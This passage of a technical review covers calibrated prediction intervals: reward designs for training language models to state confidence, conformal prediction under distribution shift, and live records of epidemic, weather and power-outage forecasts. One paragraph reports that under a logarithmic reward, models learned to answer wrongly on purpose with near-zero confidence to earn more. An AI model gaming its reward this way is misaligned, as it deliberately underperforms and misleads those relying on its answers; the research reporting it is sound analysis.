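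Both corrections widen an interval equally on each side, so neither recenters one that is in the wrong place. If a model's estimates are usually too low, much of the width added at the lower end is wasted. Calibrating each bound separately, as Romano and colleagues describe, would add more of the width on the side where the answers usually fall.

### Training with proper scores

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is correct, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence c with each answer and used the reward

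correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper score for probabilities. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. With a stated confidence of 70%, the expected reward is 0.49, and with a stated confidence of 100% it is only 0.40. In general, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

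Other combinations can reward deliberate mistakes. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a reward that replaces the Brier term with a logarithmic one. Under this reward, a model with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 if it reports that chance accurately. It earns more, about 0, if it deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence near zero. The researchers found that models learned to exploit rewards of this kind on some datasets.

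Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the Brier reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, calibration error averaged 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the Brier reward. The improvement carried over only in part, and the remaining gap of 21 percentage points is still large.

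The study also gives a reason to be cautious about intervals built from token probabilities. In the model with ordinary training, the probability of the answer's tokens was a poor measure of confidence, with a calibration error of 0.36. Such a model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so it assigns the final tokens a high probability whether or not the answer is right. GPT-4o-mini, however, gave its whole-number answers without reasoning first.

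In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended the method to sets of answers. The model gives several answers, each with a confidence, and the reward averages the Brier penalty over them. One example output lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. Like an interval, such a set should contain the truth at some rate, but the researchers point out that their method doesn't guarantee that the set covers a fixed share of the probability.

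The interval score is the natural reward for numerical ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko propose using their logarithmic version of it to train forecasting models, but don't test this. No published experiment appears to have used this reward to train a language model to write better ranges.

Unlike the rewards for single answers, the interval score needs no separate term for accuracy. The best expected score improves as the forecaster's uncertainty shrinks, so a forecaster gains nothing from a deliberately bad forecast. But the penalties have no upper limit, so a few mistakes about units could dominate the training. Capping the penalties would prevent that, but it would also weaken the incentive to give wide intervals when large errors are possible.

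Training could also stall if a model almost never writes wide ranges, because reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem for confidence scores. A model that habitually states the same few values rarely produces others during training. The paper proposes training the model on examples with more varied confidence before reinforcement learning begins.

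*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The model gives a single number each time it answers, and the spread of its repeated answers supplies the interval. During training, the model answers each question 12 times, and the reward for each answer is how much it improves the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of the whole group.

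Suppose the true value is 5 and three answers are 3, 4 and 8. A reward based on squared error would rank 8 last by a wide margin. Under the group reward, 4 and 8 each score 0.36, and 3 scores 0.11. The 8 scores well because without it, all the answers would be too low.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on five datasets covering the running time and memory use of computer programs and the properties of molecules. The coverage of its 90% intervals differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 points for a model trained to imitate correct answers and 42 points for one rewarded for small squared errors. All three figures were measured after the same further correction to the spread, so they don't measure the effect of training alone. The results still suggest that rewarding accuracy alone can make the intervals much less reliable, because it penalizes any variation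 between answers.

Two other papers train models to express numerical uncertainty in forms other than a range. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) uses the CRPS to reward a model for the probabilities it gives to ordered bins of program speed. In *From Critic to Confidence* (2026), a second network learns to predict how accurate each numerical answer will be, and its prediction serves as a confidence score. Bin probabilities would be easy to convert into intervals, but a confidence score would be hard to convert without further data on the size of the errors.

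### Causes inside the model

In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence. They had two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, the researchers replaced only that answer with the correct one and compared the model's internal activity on the two versions of the text.

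They traced most of the effect to a small group of components in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. Adjusting the activity of ten components also cut calibration error on one dataset, from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama.

Those figures partly overstate the improvement, because a model can get a low calibration error by giving every answer the same rating, equal to its average accuracy. For Llama, a weaker adjustment left a larger calibration error (0.06) but gave a better Brier score, which also measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The components may also partly reflect a tendency to favor answers the model generated itself, because the researchers focused on cases where confidence fell when the correct answer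 replaced the model's own.

Zhao and colleagues studied confidence ratings, not intervals, and the same components may not control both. A rating expresses confidence directly in a single number, whereas the width of an interval depends on two numbers in the units of the question. Adjusting the same components while a model writes its bounds would show whether the intervals widen, and whether they widen most on the questions where the model's errors are largest.

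## When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction fails if errors grow after calibration. Suppose a hospital calibrates on many patients and finds errors spread evenly between 0 and 10 days. Its 90% intervals extend 9 days on either side of each prediction. If the largest error grows by half a day each month, coverage falls as follows.

| Months after calibration | Largest error | Coverage of "90%" intervals |
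|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | 90% |
| 6 | 13 days | 69% |
| 12 | 16 days | 56% |

The intervals stay 18 days wide and keep their 90% label. Calibrating on more patients from the original period wouldn't help, because it would only measure the old errors more precisely. If the largest error instead shrank to 8 days, coverage would rise to 100% and the intervals would be wider than necessary.

### How the cases can change

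Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In the earlier hospital example, coverage was 100% for the 80% of patients with routine cases and 50% for the 20% with complicated ones. If a nearby hospital closes and complicated cases become half of the total, coverage falls from 90% to 75%, even though the model predicts outcomes for each kind of patient as well as before. A similar shift occurs when someone calibrates a language model on questions about health and then asks it about company revenues.

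The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. Suppose the model's errors range evenly from 10 days too low to 10 days too high, so that the 90% intervals again extend 9 days each way. A new rehabilitation program then shortens every recovery by 5 days. Predictions now range from 5 days too low to 15 days too high, and coverage falls to 70%. This change shows up only in new outcomes, because the patients look the same as before. Ben Recht's objection about predictions that change the outcomes concerns this kind of shift.

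Using a model to choose new cases can also cause a shift. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. Their main example is an engineer who trains a model on proteins of known brightness, then uses it to design a brighter one. The relation between a protein's sequence and its brightness stays the same, but the choice of the new protein depends on the model, and therefore on its training data.

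Choosing the cases with the highest predictions can make intervals contain the truth far less often than claimed, because the highest predictions are the most likely to be overestimates. Suppose 100 candidate proteins are equally bright and the model's errors in predicting brightness are independent and normally distributed. A 90% interval has a 90% chance of containing the true brightness of a candidate picked at random. For the candidate with the highest prediction, the interval contains the true brightness only if none of the 100 predictions is too high by more than half the interval's width. The chance of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Real candidates differ in brightness, which usually makes the effect smaller.

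Some changes in the data don't lower coverage. In a comment on Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, someone who predicts individual health insurance claims reported very good coverage over long periods, despite having expected Covid to disrupt it. The commenter's measures of drift tended to suggest that everything was drifting all the time. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the theory. Coverage depends on the distribution of the errors, so a shift in the inputs that leaves that distribution unchanged doesn't reduce coverage.

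### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that have become more common. The weight of a case with inputs x is

w(x) = (density of x among new cases) ÷ (density of x among calibration cases)

When complicated cases go from 20% to 50% of patients, each complicated case gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each routine case 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The method then converts the weights into shares:

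share of case i = w(xᵢ) ÷ [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(new case)]

The new case also gets a share, which the method assigns to an infinite error because the true error is still unknown. The method then adds up the shares, starting from the smallest error, and sets the threshold q to the error at which the total first reaches at least 90%. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

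Suppose, as before, that errors are spread evenly up to 2 days for routine patients and up to 20 days for complicated ones. With plenty of data, reweighting raises q from 10 to 16 days. The intervals then contain the true recovery time for all the routine patients and 80% of the complicated ones, which averages to 90% in the new mix. The complicated patients' intervals still miss twice as often as the label implies, because the guarantee applies only to the average across all patients.

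The proof requires that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, that the density ratio is known, and that every kind of new case could have appeared in the calibration data. Cases that were possible but very rare in the calibration data get large weights. If a new case's weight is more than 10% of the combined weight of that case and the calibration cases, the 90% interval becomes infinite. The user can then at least tell that the calibration set contains too little information about such cases.

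Developers usually have to estimate the ratio, which they can do by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This doesn't require outcomes for the new inputs, so a hospital could reweight its calibration set before any of the new patients had recovered. Sometimes a summary of the new inputs is enough. Tibshirani and colleagues describe two hospitals whose patients differ only in the share with some sensitive characteristic, such as sex. The second hospital can then disclose that share without disclosing each patient's characteristic.

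They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by airfoils, each with five inputs, such as frequency and air speed. In each of 5,000 trials, they used a quarter of the data to fit a linear model, a quarter to calibrate it and half to test it. They then created a shift by resampling the test cases so that low frequencies and one other property became more common.

| Test data | Method | Average coverage of 90% intervals |
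|---|---|---|
| No shift | Ordinary conformal | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary conformal | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted, true ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weighted, estimated ratio | 91.0% |

Reweighting therefore restored average coverage, even with estimated ratios. But the test conditions were favorable, because the researchers created the shift by resampling, which left the relation between inputs and noise unchanged, and because one of their two classifiers, logistic regression, had the right form for the shift. The other, a random forest, also averaged 91.0% coverage, but its intervals were sometimes much longer. It occasionally gave an input a 100% probability of being a new case, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers had to cap its probabilities.

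Coverage also varied more from trial to trial than without a shift, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the threshold. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For a hospital with 80 routine and 20 complicated calibration cases, the effective sample size is 100²/156.25 = 64, so the 100 patients provide about as much information as 64 would without a shift. In the airfoil test, ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data showed almost the same variation in coverage when the calibration set was cut to the effective size. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) repeated the airfoil design with a different algorithm, which resamples the calibration cases according to the true ratios. The algorithm's coverage stayed closer to 90%, with intervals of similar width.

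### Proteins designed by the model

For proteins designed by a model, the weights are harder to define, because a different training set would have led to different designs. To compute each training protein's weight, Fannjiang and colleagues leave that protein out, add the new protein with a candidate value for its brightness, and retrain the model. The weight is the probability that the retrained model would propose the left-out protein, divided by that protein's original probability of entering the training data. With enough data, a developer can avoid this retraining by keeping a separate calibration set. Once the developer has trained the model and fixed the design procedure, this set is independent of the designs, so the weights of Tibshirani and colleagues apply.

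Protein designers have an advantage over hospitals because they choose the design procedure and often know how the training proteins were generated. When they know both, they can calculate the density ratio instead of estimating it.

The first test used a dataset with laboratory measurements for all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions, so the researchers could check any design. They trained models on 96, 192 or 384 proteins and sampled designs with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ favored designs with higher predictions. Over 2,000 trials per setting, coverage of the 90% intervals stayed close to 90% and never exceeded 92.4%. But the intervals widened as λ increased. At the highest λ, with 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals contained the entire range of brightness in the dataset.

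The second test used over 8 million measured sequences for the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with 10,000 calibration cases per trial. Coverage was again very close to 90%, but at the most aggressive setting, more than 17% of the intervals were infinite. An infinite interval always contains the true value, so coverage among the finite intervals must have been about (90 − 17)/83, or 88%. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using such results to choose the design setting, λ. Here they would stop at 4 or 5, before infinite intervals become common.

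### Giving recent cases more weight

Often nobody knows the density ratio, or the relation between inputs and outcomes is itself drifting. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the developer choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, with higher weights for cases that seem more like the new one. The method finds the threshold from the weighted errors as before, except that the new case always has a weight of 1. The loss of coverage is then at most

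(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) ÷ (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole list of errors changes if case i and the new case trade places. The measure is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The proof involves picking one of the n + 1 cases at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The threshold is defined so that the chance of picking a case with an error above it is at most 10%. If swapping the new case with the picked case made no difference, the new case's chance of a miss would also be at most 10%. Otherwise, each case can add at most dᵢ times its share of the total weight to that chance.

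For independent cases, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the distance between the error distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose errors ranged up to 10 days in the older half of a large calibration set, and range up to 15 days in the newer half and for the new case. For the old cases, t is 1/3 and dᵢ is at most 5/9. With equal weights, the bound on the loss of coverage is 28 percentage points. The actual loss is 10 points, because the threshold is 12 days, which covers 12/15 = 80% of new errors instead of 90%. Giving the old cases no weight would reduce both the bound and the actual loss to zero, but would also halve the calibration set.

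If drift is gradual, the developer can give older cases less weight, with a case from k steps ago weighted ρᵏ for some ρ below 1. If the distribution moves by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 2 percentage points when ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001. If the distribution instead changed suddenly k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is nearly 100 points just after the change, which guarantees almost no coverage, but it falls to 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

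If the weights on older cases decay faster, coverage recovers sooner after a change, but the intervals are based on less data. With ρ = 0.99 and a long history, the effective sample size is about 199. The new case is assigned an infinite error, which has about 1 − ρ of the total weight. When ρ is 0.9 or below, that share is at least 10%, so every 90% interval is infinite.

The researchers tested the method with ρ = 0.99 on simulated data and on electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. As a control, they randomly shuffled the electricity data to make the cases exchangeable.

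| Data | Ordinary conformal | Weighted calibration | Weighted calibration and model fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity, original order | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

Both tests used the same 3,444 cases, so the shuffled data are strong evidence that the order of the cases caused the shortfall. Most of the misses came in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier. Giving recent cases more weight in both fitting and calibrating the model also made the intervals 7% narrower than those of ordinary conformal prediction, because the model adapted to the changes and its errors shrank.

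### Adjusting the level after each outcome

A system that learns each outcome before its next prediction can use its own misses as feedback. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α in the recipe with a working value αₜ, which they update after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which tends to widen the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss. If more than one interval in ten misses, αₜ falls over time and the intervals tend to widen.

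The long-run miss rate must approach α, whatever the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns an infinite interval, which can't miss, so αₜ must rise at the next step. If αₜ goes above 1, the method returns an empty interval, which must miss, so αₜ must fall. Each step changes αₜ by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

αₜ at the end = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses)

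Solving for the miss rate, its distance from α equals the distance between the first and last values of αₜ, divided by γT. Therefore

|miss rate − α| ≤ [max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] ÷ (γT)

With γ = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.1, the right side is 0.91/(0.01T) = 91/T. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate is within about 0.09 of the target, so coverage could be from 81% to 99%. Reducing the bound to one percentage point takes 9,100 steps, or about 25 years of daily forecasts. The bound is a worst case, and actual coverage is usually much closer to the target.

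The guarantee can hold even when most intervals are useless, because infinite and empty intervals count like any others. Suppose someone sets the step size γ to 10, though nobody would choose a value like this in practice. A hit now raises αₜ by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. Starting from 0.1, the first interval is ordinary. If it hits, αₜ becomes 1.1 and the next interval is empty. That interval misses, αₜ drops to −7.9, and eight infinite intervals follow before αₜ returns to 0.1. Coverage over the ten steps is exactly 90%, but nine of the ten intervals are useless. The bound is also tighter than before, at 1.09/T.

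Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their tests. In the first, they predicted stock volatility, measured by the squared daily return. They refitted a standard volatility model each day to the previous 1,250 trading days and tracked coverage over 500-day windows. With a fixed α, coverage moved far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage varied no more than it would if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing. They examined 12 stocks and present in detail four for which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method worked well for all 12.

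That result depended on the choice of score. The researchers had divided each error by the predicted volatility. When they used the raw error instead, coverage varied much more widely even with the adaptive updates, because the typical error size changed faster than αₜ could adjust.

The second test predicted the vote for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in 2020. The researchers ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, to imitate how results arrive on election night. With a fixed α, coverage over the latest 300 counties dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%. In both tests the method received each outcome before making the next prediction. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that outcomes often arrive late or in batches, which their method doesn't handle.

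### Coverage in short windows

Someone planning tomorrow's electricity supply needs intervals that work tomorrow, not on average over 25 years. Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, measured the adaptive method's coverage in windows of 24 steps, which for hourly data is one day. They also showed that the shortfall in any window is

(αₜ at the start − αₜ at the end) ÷ (γ × number of steps)

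This follows from adding up the updates within the window, and it shows how slowly the method can react. With γ = 0.001, the value used in several experiments, a day with six misses has 75% coverage but lowers αₜ only from 0.1 to 0.0964, which raises the next day's target coverage from 90% to 90.4%.

In a simulated series, the researchers suddenly increased the noise to between 2.3 and 2.8 times its previous level. Over the 180 steps after each of three such jumps, the adaptive method's 90% intervals contained only 70% to 72% of outcomes. The method adjusted slowly partly because its step size was a fifth of the one Gibbs and Candès chose.

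On nine series of wind, solar and hydro power, the 90% intervals from an uncorrected neural network contained between 43% and 92% of outcomes, depending on the series. With the adaptive method, the range was 88% to 91%. The correction could make intervals much wider, by a factor of 3.7 for one solar plant.

Sanchela and Anand emphasize that only 61% of the 24-step windows reached 90% coverage. A window needs at least 22 hits out of 24 to reach 90%, and even an ideal forecaster, whose intervals each had an independent 90% chance of containing the truth, would manage that only 56% of the time. The average shortfall per window, counting windows above 90% as zero, is more informative. It was about 4 percentage points for the adaptive method and 2.5 for the ideal forecaster, so the adaptive method's misses did cluster, but only moderately.

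The researchers propose a modified update that gives past misses more weight if they occurred during a bad stretch. After the simulated jumps, it raised coverage to 86% and made the intervals 26% to 38% wider. On the power data, the share of windows that reached 90% coverage rose to 73%. But overall coverage also rose to an average of 92.6%, and the intervals became 4% to 57% wider. An ideal forecaster with 92.6% coverage would reach 90% in 74% of windows, so wider intervals throughout could account for the whole increase in that share.

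Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, found larger local failures in three time-series foundation models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. For daily bike rentals in Washington, the models' 80% intervals contained 78% to 82% of outcomes on average, but coverage fell below 60% over some stretches of 100 forecasts. Errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks.

Their main measure is the typical distance, in percentage points, between coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts and the 80% target. If misses were independent, chance alone would produce a distance of about 4 points. These are the ranges across the three models for forecasts one to four steps ahead.

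| Series | Model's own intervals | Adaptive conformal | Volatility-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 7.3–8.3 | 10.0–10.8 | 4.5–5.1 |
| Colorado River flow | 8.9–12.0 | 19.2–20.1 | 6.0–6.2 |
| Electricity demand | 8.0–10.3 | 15.1–16.1 | 4.8–5.7 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 7.5–8.9 | 15.2–16.0 | 6.3–6.4 |

The adaptive method's coverage averaged 77% to 81%, close to the target, but its local coverage was less stable than the uncorrected models'. The method still did worse than the volatility correction when other step sizes were used.

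The volatility correction reacts to the size of an error, whereas the adaptive update is the same for a near miss and an enormous one. It divides each error by the spread that the model had forecast, giving a ratio e, and then predicts the scale s of the next ratio:

s² (next) = ω + a × e² + b × s² (current)

Suppose ω = 0.05, a = 0.1, b = 0.85 and the current scale is 1. After an error five times the forecast spread, the next s² is 0.05 + 2.5 + 0.85 = 3.4, so the next interval is about 1.8 times as wide. The method reacts quickly but loses the distribution-free guarantee, because it relies on a particular model of how volatility evolves. Its advantage was smaller for 95% intervals at longer horizons, where the adaptive method became competitive on the Colorado River series.

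### Knowledge of the shift

Hullman criticizes medical papers that present some conformal methods as robust to distribution shift without further assumptions. Hullman sees no "knowledge-free" way around a failure of exchangeability. Even the method with the weakest assumptions, from Gibbs and colleagues, requires the user to choose a class of shifts to protect against. The nonconformity score doesn't provide an automatic warning of a shift either, though some papers suggest it does. When the score is the size of the error, nobody can calculate it for a new patient until the outcome is known.

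The weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues supports Hullman's point. Its user has to know how the mix of inputs changed and that the relation between inputs and outcomes stayed the same. If that relation also changed, coverage could be far too low even with exactly the right weights.

The method of Barber and colleagues needs less, and its bound holds for any data. But the bound depends on unknown distances, so a user can't tell whether it allows coverage to fall by 2 points or 50. The researchers say that qualitative knowledge, such as knowing that the drift is gradual, is usually enough to choose good weights. They also accept that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new case that bears no resemblance to the old ones.

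Adaptive conformal inference bounds the miss rate over a long sequence without any knowledge of the shift. It does this by reacting to past misses, so it has to keep receiving the true outcomes, and it allows long runs of misses along the way. For coverage at a single step, Gibbs and Candès have to assume that shifts are small and follow a particular kind of random process. Hullman is therefore still right about the next patient's interval, which is what a doctor would want to rely on.

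## Records of forecasting systems in use

An operational record contains the intervals that forecasters issued before anyone knew the outcomes. A back-test runs a system on past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. Back-tests are quicker, but they can give a system information it wouldn't have had at the time. Much of the evidence on COVID-19 forecasts comes from an operational record, while the evidence on AI weather forecasts and power outage forecasts comes from back-tests.

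### Weekly COVID-19 forecasts

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Research groups, companies and individuals submitted forecasts each week, some from machine-learning models and others from simulations of how the disease spreads. The Hub archived the submissions and combined them into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC used in its public communications.

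Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models' live forecasts of weekly deaths in the 50 states, made one to four weeks ahead between April 2020 and October 2021. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% |
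| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% |
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 84% | 41% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% |

The baseline predicted that the latest weekly number would continue, with intervals based on past changes from week to week. Only three of the other 27 models had higher coverage at the 95% level. The ensemble's coverage was similar to the baseline's, but its weighted interval score, which combines interval scores at several levels, was 39% better.

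Coverage was less reliable when deaths were changing quickly. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95% but were very wide. Over the whole period, most models had about the same coverage one week and four weeks ahead, but during these waves coverage was generally lower at four weeks.

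Forecasts of new cases did much worse than forecasts of deaths. Deaths follow cases, so forecasters can use case counts to predict deaths, but they have no equally clear early signal for cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million live forecasts. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories contained the reported number less than half the time, even one week ahead. Coverage also fell below 50% as the Delta and Omicron waves grew, and it was lower four weeks ahead than one week ahead. In the last case forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, the intervals missed the reported number in most locations at every horizon.

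Only one team, LNQ-ens1, had at least 90% coverage at the national, state and county levels. It stopped submitting in June 2021, so its record excludes the Delta and Omicron waves. The millions of forecasts contain less evidence about turning points than their number suggests, because they span 74 weeks and a handful of waves that hit many places at once.

More recent results are better. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, a review by a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, covers forecasts of hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. The 95% intervals that the group submitted for COVID-19 contained the true value between 94% and 96% of the time. Other teams' intervals tended to be too narrow, especially for influenza. But many states had little or no COVID-19 wave that winter, so the season was a weak test of how the intervals would perform in a surge.

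In October 2026, the CDC was still publishing intervals in its *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) for hospital admissions and emergency department visits, up to two weeks beyond the current week.

### AI-written models and revised data

Hospitals and health departments often correct their figures after publishing them. Suppose a state first reports 80 weekly admissions and later corrects the number to 100. If admissions stay at 100 the next week, a live forecaster who started from 80 and gave an interval of 65 to 95 will miss the true value. In a back-test with the corrected data, the same method would start from 100 and give an interval of 85 to 115, which contains it.

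This problem affected a prominent test of an AI system that writes forecasting programs. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), several of the system's programs outperformed the Hub's ensemble in a back-test. Over the whole 2024–25 season, the AI-written model's weighted interval score for COVID-19 hospitalizations was 11% better than the ensemble's. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced nearly all of this gain to revised data. The model and the ensemble scored the same where the last figure before the forecast later changed by at most 1%, but the model's score was 31% better where that figure changed by more than 25%.

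When the Delphi group gave one of its influenza models corrected data, the model's score improved by about 20% and its intervals contained the outcome more often.

*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later live test of a revised version of the AI system, in the 2025–26 season. Bracher and Funk report that the system topped the leaderboards for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. The live test is much stronger evidence of skill than the back-test, but a good score doesn't establish that the system's intervals contained the truth as often as claimed.

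### AI weather forecasts

In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), Asch, Rossellini and colleagues back-tested three global weather models on temperature and precipitation from 2022 to 2024. GenCast and AIFS-ENS are AI models, and NeuralGCM combines machine learning with physical equations. Each produces between 25 and 56 forecasts for the same day, and the raw 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those forecasts.

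The researchers corrected these intervals with an adaptive update like that of Gibbs and Candès, separately for every location, variable and lead time. The outcome of a five-day forecast is unknown for five days, so they had to extend the coverage proof to delayed outcomes. In the version they prove, the update adds or removes padding in the units of the variable, and after T forecasts

|miss rate − α| ≤ b/(ηT) + τ/T

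where b is the range of possible values, η is the step size and τ is the delay, counted in forecasts. With daily forecasts five days ahead, the second term is half a percentage point after 1,000 forecasts, so the delay barely weakens the long-run guarantee. It matters more when the weather changes suddenly, because the system will issue several more forecasts before it learns of the first miss.

The raw intervals were usually too narrow, though some of NeuralGCM's precipitation intervals were too wide. Coverage also varied by region. GenCast's temperature intervals did better over the ocean than over land, while NeuralGCM's did better over land. After correction, average coverage was almost exactly 90% for both temperature and precipitation, and the correction also worked at lead times from 1 to 15 days.

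The researchers assessed the width added by the correction indirectly. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) hardly changed, and the forecasts' spread generally matched their errors better than before. This suggests that the correction didn't widen intervals needlessly, but a farmer or grid operator would still want to know how many degrees or millimeters it added to a 90% interval.

Raw coverage was lower on extreme days, when temperature or precipitation exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. The correction raised coverage of extreme temperatures, though not to 90%, and hardly helped with extreme precipitation. Even a calibrated forecaster would fall short on days chosen by their outcomes, as on the news questions grouped by true value. For example, if temperatures are normally distributed and a calibrated forecast explains three-quarters of their variance, its 90%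 intervals would contain the truth on only about 76% of the days above the 95th percentile. Asch and colleagues take the raw shortfall as a sign that the models misjudge the likelihood of extremes, but some shortfall would occur even if they didn't.

The back-test was probably easier than live use for two reasons. AIFS-ENS's training data included 2022 and 2023. The researchers also took the true weather from a reanalysis, a reconstruction that combines observations with a weather model. Reanalysis data can take days to appear, so a live system might have to wait longer for its corrections or use other observations.

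### Power outages during hurricanes

Before a storm, US electric utilities request repair crews from one another and decide where to station them. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, used AI weather forecasts to predict which counties would have outages and how severe they would be, measured by customers without power relative to the number of homes. They trained the model on data from 2022, calibrated conformalized quantile regression on data from 2023 and back-tested it on data from 2024.

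The 90% intervals for severity contained 86.1% of outcomes. The researchers call this figure optimistic, because they had also used the 2023 data to decide when to stop training. Coverage was far lower for some kinds of storm:

| Hazard | County-periods with outages, 2024 | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclone | 1,783 | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| Flood | 1,557 | 58.4% | 83.8% |
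| Thunderstorms and other convective storms | 3,162 | 77.7% | 87.5% |

Coverage for winter storms and wind was above 83%. Even if the intervals for those two classes had never missed, coverage across all five classes would have been only 72%. More than half of the outages in the 86.1% figure must therefore have come from outside the five classes, and coverage for those outages was much higher.

The calibration year had only 448 county-periods with tropical outages, a quarter as many as in 2024, when hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton struck. The paper describes 2023 as a year without a major hurricane landfall, although Idalia reached Florida that August as a Category 3 storm. The 2024 figures come from a handful of hurricanes, so coverage in another season could be quite different.

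More than half of the outcomes during the hurricanes fell outside the stated range, so a utility that used these intervals to decide how many crews to request would have been badly misled. It would have been short of crews when the outcome was above the range, and would have kept crews idle at great expense when it was below. The intervals missed this often even though they were wide. Their average width on a logarithmic scale was 1.97, so the upper bound was typically about seven times the lower one, as in a range from 6% to 43% of homes.

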